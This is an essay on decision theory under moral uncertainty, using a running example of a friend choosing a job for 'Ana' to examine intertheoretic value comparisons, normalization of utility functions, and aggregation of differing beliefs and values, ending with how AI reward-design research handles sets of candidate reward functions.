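Tarsney looks for shared values instead of matching ratios. He imagines Clara, who is sure that pleasure is valuable but unsure whether beauty is too. If the value of pleasure doesn't depend on anything she is unsure of, she can measure beauty in units of pleasure. If p is her probability that only pleasure matters, the expected value of an option is its pleasure plus (1 − p) times its beauty.

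Ana's friend could use visits from Ana's sister in the same way. Suppose that under u, having the research post rather than the clinic is worth as much to Ana as 20 visits, while under v, having the clinic rather than the research post is worth 10. If a visit matters equally to both versions of Ana, the gap between the two jobs is twice as large under u. Equal treatment then gives u a weight of 2/3 on the original scale, and the research post comes first. If the friend measures by evenings with Ana's choir, the gap might be worth 30 evenings under both functions, and the part-time post comes first. The friend then knows only that the gap under u is between one and two times the gap under v, which rules out the clinic but doesn't decide between the other two jobs.

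Tarsney warns that two theories can value the same thing for different reasons, so we can't assume that they value it equally. If the research Ana likes the visits as a break from work, and the clinic Ana likes them because family comes first, then the visits are a poor basis for comparing their utility functions. The reasons behind a theory can also settle comparisons that its numbers leave open. For example, a theory that gives double weight to the interests of the badly off might value those interests more than utilitarianism does, or value everyone else's less. If there is no further explanation for the double weight, Tarsney thinks we can still say that the theory values the interests of the badly off at least as much as utilitarianism does, but no more than twice as much.

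He also suggests that two theories with nothing in common can be compared through a third. If one theory assigns value only to pleasure and another only to knowledge, a theory that assigns value to both can supply the exchange rate. For Ana, a third extrapolation that assigns value to both research and the clinic could do this. But several such comparisons may be inconsistent with each other. In an example from MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, a unit of pleasure equals a unit of knowledge on one theory, a unit of knowledge equals a unit of beauty on another, and a unit of beauty equals two units of pleasure on a third. Together, these imply that one unit of pleasure equals two. Tarsney answers that someone who believes all this needs to explain why one of the goods changes in value between theories. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that this assumes each good has the same value on every theory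 unless something explains the difference, and that a sceptic denies this assumption.

Money could also provide the common scale. A commenter on Armstrong's post proposes giving a dollar the same value on every theory. Suppose Ana would pay up to $50,000 to have the research post instead of the clinic under u, and up to $20,000 for the reverse under v. The gap between the two jobs is then 2.5 times as large under u, which gives u a weight of about 0.71, and the research post ranks first. But if a dollar hardly matters on some theory, this scaling magnifies every other value on that theory. The commenter suggests reducing this risk by using a small share of everything the person owns as the unit, instead of a dollar. Even so, if the version of Ana who prefers the clinic expects to be poorer, each dollar may matter more to her, and $20,000 would then understate how much she wants the clinic.

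### Working backwards from decisions

Ross also suggested starting with a judgment about what to do under uncertainty. Suppose the friend is 20% confident in u and 80% confident in v, and judges that the research post and the clinic are equally good choices for Ana given that uncertainty. Then 0.2 times the gap between the two options under u must equal 0.8 times the gap under v, so the gap is four times as large under u.

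MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think this gets the explanation backwards. They imagine Kate, who thinks it 20% likely that she has a strong duty to give much of her money to the poor. It seems right for her to give, but only because we already see that more is at stake if the duty exists. They suggest instead that the strength of a moral reason is a real quantity, like mass, that could have been greater or smaller. On this view, two theories could agree about every choice while one of them makes all our reasons twice as strong. This would explain what a comparison means, but it doesn't help us find the ratio. It also depends on moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts, and there is no obvious counterpart for facts about what Ana wants.

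The philosopher Stefan Riedener accepts Ross's order of explanation. He thinks comparisons between theories don't exist independently of people who are uncertain about them, but result from ideal deliberation, guided by norms for forming beliefs, about what a person should do given the uncertainty. On this view, to say that the gap is four times as large under u is just to say that the two jobs are equally good for someone who is 20% confident in u. There can still be reasons for that judgment, as long as they aren't themselves comparisons of scale. Riedener expects many of these comparisons to be rough, because slightly improving one option often won't settle which is better.

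This fits Ana's case better than an objective scale, because she could take part in the deliberation. Her friend could ask her, "If you were equally likely to turn out like either of these women, which job should I pick for you?" Her answer would settle part of the comparison without any statistics. But that answer would come from the present Ana, and the friend considered u and v because her present wishes might be mistaken.

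Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, asks how much the decision-maker wants an option on the supposition that a theory is true, rather than how good the option is according to that theory. All the numbers then come from one person's desires, so they can share a scale. In Ana's case, the friend would ask how much she wants the clinic on the supposition that v is right about her. She might say very little, because she dreads becoming the sort of person v describes. That answer would measure her present feelings about v, not what is at stake for her if v is right.

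### Rankings without numbers, and questions without theories

All of these methods require more than a ranking from each theory. In *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, Carr considers theories that rank options but don't specify how far apart they are. Even if we know how the stakes of such theories compare, we have no numbers to average. Suppose one way of idealizing Ana shows only that she ranks the research post first, the part-time post second and the clinic last. The part-time post could then be worth anything between 0 and 1. Carr would represent such a theory by a range of possible values, which leaves the part-time post's place in the even mixture unsettled, as it was when the research Ana hadn't made up her mind.

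MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord would score each option by how many others it beats and then equalize the variances. In Ana's case, this puts the part-time post exactly halfway between the other two options under u, and the post comes first in the even mixture. But the halfway position comes from the scoring rule, not from anything Ana prefers.

Carr has also defended a way to handle moral uncertainty without dividing it among complete theories. The friend could likewise set u and v aside and ask narrower questions, such as how much Ana would miss her colleagues or how much it matters to her that the clinic stays in the family. Suppose the friend measures the answers in visits from Ana's sister, and thinks the research post is equally likely to be worth 10 or 30 visits to Ana, and the clinic equally likely to be worth 10 or 20. The averages are 20 and 15, so the friend can conclude that the research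 post is better without comparing two complete utility functions.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues agree that people usually think about particular moral claims. But they argue that to work out how good an option is if a claim is true, we have to average over all the complete theories on which it is true, so we still have to compare theories. The friend makes this comparison in choosing a yardstick, since the calculation assumes that a visit is worth the same to Ana whatever the other answers are. The narrower questions still make the task easier, because the friend has to defend that assumption for only one good.

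### Are versions of one person easier to compare?

Everyday speech suggests that two extrapolations of one person can be put on a common scale. *Moral Uncertainty* gives the example of Laura, who used to think stealing from big corporations was mildly wrong and now thinks it outrageous. Most people would understand this to mean that her view has grown stronger, without first needing a theory of scales.

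Extrapolations also have a common origin, which rival moral theories often lack. The friend can trace how the present Ana's values changed on the way to u. Suppose that she now values the research post and the clinic each as much as ten visits from her sister. In one history, she learns that the clinic would run just as well without her, and its value falls to six visits. In another, she discovers a talent for research, and the value of the research post rises to 30 visits. She then favors the research post by four visits in the first history and by 20 in the second. If the part-time post lies 60% of the way from the clinic to the research post in both, the two histories lead to the same u for the three jobs. But if v favors the clinic by eight visits, equal treatment puts the clinic first in the first history and the research post first in the second. A statistical rule that considers only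 the three jobs would rank them the same way in both histories.

The method works only if the value of a visit stays the same throughout. *Moral Uncertainty* describes a woman who at first cares more about her family than about strangers and later cares about everyone equally. She may have come to care less about her family or more about strangers, and we can't tell which from her new ranking of options. We would have to know why she changed her mind. Ana's friend can likewise check whether the steps that led to u and v gave Ana any reason to value her sister's visits differently.

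Checking one step at a time is easier than comparing u and v directly, but small errors can build up. Nine errors of 5% in the same direction multiply to a factor of about 1.55, which could more than eliminate the part-time post's lead.

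## Does a normalized set stay normalized when its members are mixed?

Suppose Ana's friend has put u and v on a common scale by making their ranges or variances equal, and now wants to add mixtures of the two to the set. The mixtures will almost always have a smaller range or variance than u and v, because averaging cancels out part of the difference between them. The friend can accept this and leave the mixtures unnormalized, or stretch each one to match u and v. If the friend stretches them, the final choice can depend on the order in which the friend combines the extrapolations.

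### How mixing reduces the spread

In Ana's original choice, u and v both have a range of 1. The even mixture gives the three jobs 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, so its range is only 0.1.

A short derivation shows when the range survives. Let x be the best option under a mixture and y the worst. The mixture's range is

a(u(x) − u(y)) + (1−a)(v(x) − v(y)).

Neither difference can be more than 1, so for any a strictly between 0 and 1, the mixture's range is 1 only if x is best and y is worst under both u and v.

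For variance, let u and v each have a variance of 1, and let r be their correlation, which is 1 if they agree perfectly and −1 if they are exactly opposed. The variance of a mixture is then

a² + (1−a)² + 2a(1−a)r = 1 − 2a(1−a)(1−r).

If two utility functions each have variance 1 and their correlation is r, their even mixture has variance (1+r)/2, which is below 1 unless r is 1. The correlation between Ana's u and v is about −0.974, so their even mixture has a variance of about 0.013.

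All six measures of spread behave similarly. If all options count equally and u and v start with the same spread, the conditions below follow from the measures' definitions.

| Measure | Even mixture of Ana's u and v, as a share of the original | When mixing preserves it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Range | 10% | u and v share a best option and a worst option |
| Maximum minus mean | 14% | they share a best option |
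| Mean minus minimum | 6% | they share a worst option |
| Standard deviation | 11% | they differ only by a constant |
| Mean difference | 10% | they never rank two options in opposite orders |
| Median deviation | 10% | they share an upper half and a lower half of the options |

Normalizing by variance is perhaps the best-justified way to give extrapolations equal say, but it is also the hardest to combine with convexity. If every function in a convex set has a variance of 1, they all rank the options the same way. If the functions have equal ranges instead, they can disagree somewhat, as long as they all have the same best option and the same worst option.

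*Geometry on the Utility Space* (Durand, Kloeckner and colleagues, 2015) has pictures that make the problem easy to see, although its subject is voting. With three options, the functions with a minimum of −1 and a maximum of 1 lie on six edges of a cube, one for each choice of best and worst option. The functions whose values sum to 0 and whose squares sum to 1 lie on a circle. A straight line between two points on the circle passes through its interior, and a straight line between points on two different edges of the cube leaves those edges. Ana's u and v are on opposite edges of the cube and about 167 degrees apart on the circle. The line between them passes close to the centre, where all three jobs are equally good.

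### Stretching the mixture

To give the even mixture a range of 1, the friend can subtract 0.5 from its values and multiply by 10, which gives 0, 0 and 1. The ranking stays the same, but on the scale the friend chose for u and v, the part-time post's lead over the other two jobs grows from 0.1 units to 1 unit. If the friend accepts any option within 0.1 units of the best, the research post is acceptable under the original mixture but not under the rescaled one.

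The difference also matters if there is another extrapolation. Suppose a third way of idealizing Ana produces a function w that assigns 1 to the research post, 0.5 to the clinic and 0 to the part-time post. The friend, who wants u, v and w to count equally, can average all three at once, or average two of them, rescale the result to a range of 1, and then add the third with a weight of one third.

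| Method | Research post | Clinic | Part-time post | Ranked first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average all three at once | 0.667 | 0.5 | 0.4 | research post |
| Average u and v, stretch, add w | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.667 | part-time post |
| Average u and w, stretch, add v | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.244 | research post |
| Average v and w, stretch, add u | 0.630 | 0.667 | 0.2 | clinic |

So Ana's career depends on which two extrapolations the friend combined first. Equalizing variances instead of ranges gives the same four winners. Without the stretching, all four methods give the numbers in the first row.

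Stretching also means that a tiny change in utility can change which job ranks first. If the part-time post were worth exactly 0.5 under both u and v, their even mixture would be indifferent between the three jobs. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* leaves such a function alone, since stretching it would mean dividing by zero. Only w would then affect the ranking, and the research post would come first. But the friend stretches a mixture more when it distinguishes less between the jobs, so if the part-time post were worth 0.501, the friend would multiply the mixture by 1,000 and the part-time post would come first.

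Economists have studied a similar problem for groups of people. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) use weakened versions of Arrow's conditions to derive a rule that sets each person's lowest utility at 0 and highest at 1, then adds up the results. In *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon (1995) considers first combining preferences within smaller groups, such as the states of a country. Society's utility function can still be a weighted sum of the groups' functions, but the weights may depend on the members' preferences and on how society is divided. If u and v form a group, their total is 1 for the research post, 1 for the clinic and 1.2 for the part-time post, a range of 0.2. The friend can safely stretch this range to 1 if they then give the group a weight of 0.2 and w a weight of 1. Giving the group a weight of 2 because it has two members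 would make its weight ten times too large.

This suggests that the friend should normalize u, v and w once and not rescale their mixtures. But a normalization is supposed to pick one scale for each utility function, and this procedure can give the same preferences two scales. Suppose the friend finds a fourth way of idealizing Ana, which leads to exactly the ranking of the even mixture. It gets a range of 1 as a new extrapolation but 0.1 as a mixture of u and v, even though Ana's preferences among the three jobs are the same in both cases.

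### Benchmarks that survive mixing

Another kind of normalization avoids the problem. Choose two outcomes, g and b, such that every extrapolation ranks g above b, and scale each function so that the difference between them is 1. For any mixture, the difference is then

a × 1 + (1−a) × 1 = 1.

The mixture already obeys the rule, so there is nothing to stretch and the order of mixing doesn't matter.

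Nau (2006), in *The shape of incomplete preferences*, uses a scale of this kind. He assumes a best and a worst outcome, sets them at 1 and 0 in every function, and proves a theorem like Dubra and colleagues' for convex sets of functions on this scale. The range rule and the benchmark rule are the same here because every function has the same best and worst outcomes.

The benchmarks require some agreement among the extrapolations, though less than Nau assumes. They can be lotteries, and they don't have to be the best and worst outcomes. The extrapolations only have to meet Danan and colleagues' condition of minimal agreement, which is that there is some pair of lotteries in which they all prefer the same one. For u and v, the part-time post and a coin toss between the other two jobs can serve as benchmarks, with a gap in utility of 0.1 under both functions.

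The pair stops working when w is added, because w gives the part-time post 0 and the coin toss 0.75. No other pair of lotteries over the three jobs works either. If we give u, v and w weights of 7/17, 8/17 and 2/17, the mixture values every job at 9/17. A strict preference shared by u, v and w would also hold in this mixture, which has no strict preferences. Conversely, for a finite set of extrapolations, if no mixture is indifferent to everything, then a suitable pair of lotteries exists. (This follows from the fact that a flat surface can separate a closed, bounded convex set from a point outside it.)

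Ana's friend therefore has to look beyond the three jobs. Suppose giving up work altogether is worth 0 under u and v, as before, and −0.6 under w. The part-time post is then 0.6 better than giving up work under all three functions and every mixture of them. With these benchmarks, u, v and w are already on a common scale, and averaging them equally in any order puts the research post first.

### How the choice of benchmarks can favour one extrapolation

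Extrapolations can agree about which benchmark is better even if the difference matters more under some than others. Suppose the friend has only u and v to consider and uses giving up work as the lower benchmark. Each of the following upper benchmarks is better than giving up work under both functions, but the even mixture ranks a different job first with each one.

| Upper benchmark | Gap under u before scaling | Gap under v before scaling | Ranked first by the even mixture after scaling |
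| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part-time post | 0.6 | 0.6 | part-time post |
| 90% chance of research post, 10% chance of clinic | 0.9 | 0.1 | clinic |
| 10% chance of research post, 90% chance of clinic | 0.1 | 0.9 | research post |

In the second row, the friend divides u by 0.9 and v by 0.1, so differences under v count nine times as much relative to those under u than before. A benchmark gives more weight to the extrapolation under which the two outcomes originally differed less, because scaling that difference up to 1 also magnifies all the other differences in the same function.

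The problem can be much larger for moral theories. *Statistical normalization methods* compares average utilitarianism, which values the average level of well-being, with total utilitarianism, which multiplies the average by the number of people. If we assume that the two theories agree about worlds with one person, then raising everyone's well-being by one unit in a world of eight billion people is worth eight billion on the total theory and one on the average theory. The total theory will decide almost every choice that affects the size of the population, even for someone who thinks it unlikely to be true. If we instead assume that the theories agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average theory will decide almost everything.

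Nau points out that assuming a best and a worst outcome is technically harmless, because we can always add one outcome that is better than all the others and one that is worse. These additions are enough for representing a ranking, but they don't help us compare u with v. Suppose we add a dream job and a nightmare job, and give them utilities of 2 and −1 under u, and 11 and −10 under v. Both functions rank the dream job first and the nightmare job last, but to set the gap between them at 1, we have to divide u by 3 and v by 21. The research post then comes first among Ana's real options in the even mixture. Some other numbers would have put a different option first, and Ana's preferences among her real options give no reason to choose one set of numbers over another.

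The friend needs a reason to think that the difference between the benchmarks matters equally to both versions of Ana. The visits from her sister were such a benchmark, and the friend had to ask why each version of Ana valued them. Without such a reason, the benchmarks still give a scale on which mixing is consistent, but the scale is only a convention.

### Convex sets of functions and sets of rankings

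If the friend takes the full hull of u and v and stretches every mixture to a range of 1, the resulting set of functions isn't convex. But the functions still represent the same rankings, except possibly complete indifference. We can call a set of rankings *closed under mixing* if, for any two rankings in it, it also contains every ranking we can get by mixing functions that represent them. This definition doesn't depend on how we scale the functions.

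Durand and colleagues similarly define the sum of two rankings as a set of rankings. If utility functions u and v represent the two rankings, their units are arbitrary, so 2u + v and u + 3v are equally legitimate sums. In line with Harsanyi's theorem, they prove that this set contains exactly the expected-utility rankings that preserve every shared comparison, including complete indifference.

Durand and colleagues also measure the distance between two rankings as the angle between their points on the circle, or on a sphere with more than three options. They imagine Betty gradually persuading Alice to adopt her preferences. If Alice takes the shortest path, the two should keep agreeing on whatever they agreed on at the start. With four or more options, and under some smoothness conditions, the angle is the only distance, apart from the choice of unit, that has this property and treats all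 the options alike. With three options, distance along the edges of the cube also has this property.

By this measure, the rankings that put the part-time post first make up about 72% of the path from u to v, or 71% along the edges of the cube, but correspond to only 20% of the weights on the original scale. Near the even mixture, the three jobs have almost the same value, so a small change in weight changes the ranking a lot. Rescaling u or v doesn't affect the 72%, but it isn't the probability that Ana should take the part-time post. Durand and colleagues intend the uniform distribution over rankings as a neutral reference point, not as a description of anyone's real preferences. They also warn that their scale can't be used to compare different people's gains and losses.

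The decision rules differ in whether they need numbers on a common scale or only rankings.

| Rule | What it needs | Effect of stretching the mixtures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unanimity, maximality, E-admissibility | rankings | none |
| Maximin, minimax regret | functions on a common scale | can change the choice |
| One weighted average | functions on a common scale, with weights | can change the choice |

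A supporter of mixtures who uses E-admissibility therefore needs the set of rankings to be closed under mixing, but doesn't need the functions representing those rankings to form a convex set. The mixtures are unnecessary for maximin and minimax regret, but stretching them does harm. Suppose Ana can choose between the research post, the clinic, an office job and a teaching post.

| Option | u | v | Even mixture | Stretched mixture |
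| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research post | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Clinic | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Office job | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Teaching post | 0.45 | 1 | 0.725 | 1 |

Under u and v alone, the office job's lowest value is 0.5 and the teaching post's is 0.45, so maximin selects the office job. Adding the ordinary mixture changes nothing. If the friend adds the stretched mixture instead, the office job's lowest value falls to 0 and maximin selects the teaching post. Minimax regret also switches to the teaching post, because the office job's largest regret rises from 0.5 to 1 while the teaching post's stays at 0.55.

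Counting an option as good enough if it falls short by at most 10% of the range causes trouble for the same reason. This rule amounts to rescaling every function, including the mixtures, to a range of 1.

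## What if the extrapolations disagree about facts as well as values?

In all of Ana's choices so far, the two versions of her, with utility functions u and v, have had the same beliefs. If they also disagree about the facts, averaging their beliefs and their values can reverse a preference that both of them hold. Mixtures then lose their main advantage, which was that they preserve every shared preference.

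### Why better-informed selves can still disagree

Extrapolation supposes that Ana knows more, which should bring her different versions closer together. *Two perspectives on consensus for (Bayesian) inference and decisions* reports that increasing evidence makes people almost certain of the truth and leads to forms of consensus. That result holds in the long run, but Ana's friend has to choose on limited evidence.

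Suppose one way of idealizing Ana makes her optimistic, and she is 90% sure that a fellowship committee will pick her. Another makes her cautious, and she puts the chance at 10%. Both versions of her then see the same evidence, which is nine times as likely if she is going to win as if she isn't. Their probabilities rise to about 99% and 50%, so they still disagree.

The versions may also have learned different facts. Someone who updates consistently ends up with the same beliefs whatever order she learns the same facts in, but if the idealization stops early, the order determines which facts she has. We can adapt an example from Mongin and Pivato's *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*. A research institute will move to one of three cities, and both versions of Ana start with probabilities of 49%, 2% and 49%. One reads a report that rules out the third city, and the other reads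 a report that rules out the first. Each now gives the second city a probability of about 4%, and so does the average of their beliefs, even though the two reports together prove that the institute is moving there.

The friend should extrapolate a little further and let each version read both reports, rather than average beliefs like these. The versions will still disagree about the fellowship because they have different starting points.

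### A plan that both versions prefer

Suppose Ana can now get the research post only by winning the fellowship. Her friend has to choose between entering her for it and accepting an improved part-time post for her, worth 0.8 under both u and v. Once entered, she goes abroad if she wins and commits herself to the clinic if she loses.

| | Research Ana | Clinic Ana | Average of both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
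| Probability of winning | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Utility of research post | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Utility of clinic | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Utility of part-time post | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Expected utility of entering | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Both versions of Ana want to enter, the research Ana because she expects to win and go abroad, and the clinic Ana because she expects to lose and stay at home. Someone with the average of their beliefs and the average of their values would think the plan worth only 0.5 and take the part-time post.

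Unequal weights can rescue this particular preference. If we put a weight of 0.95 on the research Ana's beliefs and on her values, the plan is worth 0.824. But that compromise goes against the two versions elsewhere. Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish proved in 1989 that when two agents differ in both probabilities and utilities, no combination of one probability function and one utility function respects all their shared strict preferences, except the two original combinations. (They assume that the agents agree about at least one pair of prizes.)

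A pair of bets shows why. Suppose the research Ana cares about funding for a laboratory, the clinic Ana cares about funding for the clinic, and neither cares about the other's cause. The friend can accept a package of two bets:

- The laboratory gains one unit if Ana wins the fellowship and loses eight if she doesn't.
- The clinic gains one unit if Ana doesn't win and loses eight if she does.

To the research Ana the package is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 8 = 0.1, and by symmetry it is worth 0.1 to the clinic Ana, so both want it. But anyone who puts her chance of winning between 1/9 and 8/9 expects both causes to lose, however they weigh one against the other. Raising the possible losses from eight units towards nine widens this range to almost the whole interval from 0.1 to 0.9. If a compromiser adopts the research Ana's 0.9 exactly, the laboratory roughly breaks even and the clinic loses heavily,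 so the compromiser can favour the package only by giving the clinic no weight, which means adopting her values as well as her beliefs. Probabilities outside the interval fail for similar reasons.

Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, proves a related impossibility in Leonard Savage's framework, where people choose between acts whose results depend on the state of the world. Suppose an observer obeys Savage's axioms and prefers one act to another whenever everyone in a group does. Under some technical assumptions, the observer has to copy one member's probabilities or utilities. If the observer must also prefer an act whenever at least one member prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative, no observer can meet all the conditions.

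The technical assumptions matter because solutions can exist when the members' utility functions are too closely related. For instance, if the part-time post were worth only 0.2 under v, u and v would be exactly opposed. Someone with the research Ana's values who put the chance of winning at about 0.989 would then respect every preference the two versions share, although neither version is that confident.

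The friend also can't avoid the impossibility by giving up expected utility for a weaker standard. Mongin and Pivato report that it still holds if we assume little more than that an option is better when its result is better in every state.

### Averaging the expected utilities

The friend can average the two versions' expected utilities for each option, rather than averaging their beliefs and values separately. Entering is then worth 0.9 and the part-time post 0.8. If both versions prefer one option to another, that option still gets the higher average, as it did when they had the same beliefs.

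But the jobs no longer have fixed values. Nau shows how to recover each job's value in a given state by dividing its contribution to the average in that state by the state's probability. With an even average, Ana's chance of winning is 0.5, and the values are as follows.

| Job | If she wins | If she loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research post | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Clinic | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Part-time post | 0.8 | 0.8 |

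According to this average, research is nine times as valuable to Ana if the committee picks her. The research Ana predicted a win, so a win raises her share of the average from 50% to 90%. But forecasting a committee well is no evidence of being right about whether research matters more to Ana than the clinic does. The increase would be reasonable if the two versions were competing to forecast the committee's decisions.

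Winning might show that she has a talent for research, and then the post could be worth more to her. But each version's utilities should already account for this. The average makes the values depend on the result even when neither version thinks they do. A disagreement about a football match would have the same effect.

*Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* extends the 1989 theorem to agents whose utilities may depend on the state. If we can tell the agents' probabilities and utilities apart, a compromise that respects their shared preferences still exists only under very restrictive conditions. Nau warns that we can't separate probabilities from utilities using preferences alone. Doubling the importance of everything that happens if Ana wins has the same effect on her choices as doubling the odds that she wins.

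The word "convex" also becomes ambiguous here. Nau explains that a set of valuations like the one in the table is typically convex, while a set of probability functions paired with fixed utility functions typically isn't, and may even consist of separate pieces. Someone who wants the set of extrapolations to be convex has to say whether they mean the beliefs, the values or the expected utilities.

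### Levi's four combinations

Levi requires the set of probabilities and the set of utilities each to be convex, and concedes that the set of expected utilities can't be convex as well. If George and Tony disagreed about both the prospects of the war and the value of its possible outcomes, he would have them consider four points of view: George's own, Tony's own, George's probabilities with Tony's utilities, and Tony's probabilities with George's utilities. Levi calls this the Cross Product Condition. Together with the convexity requirements, it means that any mixture of the beliefs can go with any mixture of the values.

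His defence is that belief and value are separable. What someone should believe depends on the evidence, and a conflict about values isn't evidence about anything else. If George and Tony keep all the averages of their probabilities open while they agree about values, he sees no reason for them to stop when they come to disagree about values but their evidence hasn't changed.

For Ana, the two new combinations are a researcher at heart who expects to lose and a clinician at heart who expects to win. Each puts the chance of getting what she wants at 10%, so the plan is worth 0.1 to her. Both would take the part-time post instead, so the preference for the plan is no longer unanimous.

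| Rule | The two original versions | All four combinations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unanimity | enter | none |
| Maximality | enter | enter, part-time post |
| E-admissibility | enter | enter, part-time post |

When the two versions had the same beliefs, adding mixtures could not change any of these verdicts in a choice between two options. Here, crossing each version's beliefs with each version's values is enough to change all three. Once all four combinations are in the set, adding mixtures of the beliefs and the values does not change the verdicts further, because the plan's largest and smallest advantages over the part-time post always occur among those four.

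Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish don't accept so much separation between probabilities and utilities. According to Levi, they derive both from the agents' overall preferences, whereas he starts from the probabilities and utilities. Nau thinks Levi's kind of set lacks a compelling basis in axioms about preference, but says it arises naturally when people assess beliefs and values independently, as they often do in practice.

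Ana's friend can ask whether the crossed versions are people Ana might become. It is easy to imagine a woman who longs for the research post and expects not to get it, but harder if the same idealization produced both the research Ana's desire for the post and her confidence that she will get it. Perhaps she could commit to such a risky career only because she was confident, and a less hopeful Ana would have grown attached to the clinic instead. That would give the friend a reason to doubt that the pessimistic researcher is an admissible extrapolation, but not a reason to share the research Ana's confidence.

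### Was the agreement worth keeping?

Losing a unanimous preference may matter less than it seems, because some unanimous preferences have no authority, as Mongin (2015) argues in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997. He imagines a poor country with old traditions that could build a bridge to a rich, fast-growing neighbour. Some of its people want the bridge because they expect it to end a way of life they consider backward. The others want it because they expect it to add a little convenience and leave their valued way of life intact. Mongin thinks an international organization shouldn't treat this unanimity as a reason to pay for the bridge.

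He calls such agreement *spurious unanimity*, meaning that people have the same preference for different reasons. On his view, a bare preference doesn't give an outside observer a reason to act, so the observer has to look at the reasons behind it. If those reasons conflict, the observer needs some way to decide between them, and the agreement doesn't provide one. So whether the bridge is a good idea is still an open question.

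The fellowship plan has the same structure. Whatever the committee decides, one version of Ana gets what she wants and the other gets her worst result. Both versions want to enter only because they disagree about the probability of winning. If both assigned it the same probability p, entering would be worth p under u and 1 − p under v. Both would then prefer entering to the part-time post only if p were above 0.8 and also below 0.2, which is impossible. If p were between 0.2 and 0.8, both would prefer the part-time post.

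A friend who compromises on beliefs and values separately would rarely want to enter her either. The friend's probability of winning would lie between 0.1 and 0.9. To favour entering her, the friend would have to set it at 0.8 or more and give u at least 87.5% of the weight, or do the reverse in favour of the clinic Ana. This fits Mongin's remark that an observer who ends up sharing a spurious preference must have endorsed one side's reasons.

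Such cases are common. Mongin shows that in Savage's framework, any difference in probabilities leads to infinitely many of them, as long as the two people rank some pair of results in opposite orders. Suppose the research Ana gives a certain party a 60% chance of winning an election and the clinic Ana gives it 50%. They then give chances of 54% and 45% to the event that the party wins and a ball drawn from an urn of ten isn't the single red one. Both versions would rather send Ana abroad if that event happens and to the clinic if it doesn't than do the reverse. It would be absurd for her friend to treat this agreement as a discovery about what Ana wants.

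### Which agreements to respect

The friend could respect only the agreements that don't depend on disputed probabilities. Mongin and Pivato describe such a proposal by the economists Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler, which counts a unanimous preference only if everyone assigns the same probabilities to the events it depends on. This restriction removes the impossibility. A compromise utility function must then be a weighted sum of the original ones, and a compromise probability function a weighted average of the original ones, with no weight equal to zero. The weights for values can differ from the weights for beliefs. These compromises are the combinations in Levi's set, except those that ignore one version's beliefs or values. The restriction therefore supports separating belief from value, as well as removing the objection to averaging.

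Agreement on probabilities isn't always trustworthy, though. In the example of the three cities, both versions were 96% sure that the institute wouldn't move to the second city, and both were wrong. Mongin and Pivato use a case like this to argue against the proposal. Such cases are less of a problem for Ana's friend, because the friend can pool what the two versions know before looking for agreement.

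Mongin's argument is less convincing when he extends it to cases without uncertainty. In another version of the bridge example, everyone knows that the bridge will end the traditional way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group welcomes only the first effect, the other only the second, and each thinks its gain outweighs its loss. Mongin considers this agreement spurious too. By that standard, so is the agreement that the part-time post is better than a coin toss between the two full-time jobs. But the post does have what each version of Ana likes about it, so both can be satisfied without either being mistaken. Conflicting beliefs about the fellowship are a much better reason to discount an agreement than different tastes.

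The line between the two kinds of case is not always clear. Mongin and Pivato report an objection by Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse that a result under one description is an uncertain prospect under a more detailed one. For example, the research Ana may rate the part-time post at 0.8 because she expects it to grow into a full research job, while the clinic Ana may rate it at 0.8 because she expects it to stay small. Their agreement about the post would then rest on conflicting beliefs as well. Hild, Jeffrey and Risse describe a case in which an observer who keeps refining the description switches between two options forever.

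The friend has to stop refining somewhere, but can at least separate out the disputed facts that would change the decision. On those facts, the friend doesn't have to accept what either version of Ana believes. A helper who knows where Fred's diamond is doesn't compromise with his mistaken guess. If Ana's friend learns that the committee picks about a third of applicants like her, entering is worth about 0.33 under u and 0.67 under v, and both sets of values favour the part-time post.

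## How have AI researchers handled sets of candidate utility functions?

Some AI systems use a set of candidate reward functions instead of one. A reward function assigns numbers to what a system does or to the situations it reaches, and the system plans or learns to get a high total. Some methods average the candidates' scores, and others use the lowest score that any candidate gives.

Engineers write these candidate functions, or a neural network learns them from people's choices without anyone first idealizing those people, so none of them is an extrapolation of a person's values. Researchers can check their results against a known standard, such as the reward function a designer intended, whereas Ana's friend has no such standard. The experiments can therefore show how different ways of combining functions behave and where they depend on scale, but not whether a mixture of u and v can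 legitimately guide action.

### Planning for the worst case

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward function for a robot that should reach a target and prefer dirt paths to grass. She forgets to penalize lava, and there is no lava where she tests the robot. The paper's method treats her function as evidence about what she wants. Functions that penalize lava would have produced the same behaviour in her tests, so they remain candidates.

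Each candidate has a probability, but a robot that maximizes expected reward makes the same plans as one that uses the candidates' weighted average, so it ignores how much they disagree about lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot use maximin, which means it takes a sample of candidates and chooses the plan whose lowest reward under any of them is highest. On simulated maps that were 5% lava, the robot reliably avoided the lava when it could recognize types of terrain directly. The same caution would also make it avoid unfamiliar things that are valuable, such as a pot of gold.

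Maximin requires a common zero, as it did for Ana, and reward functions don't come with one. If the same path, left or right, has a value of 0 under every candidate, the robot takes that path unless the other one scores higher under every candidate.

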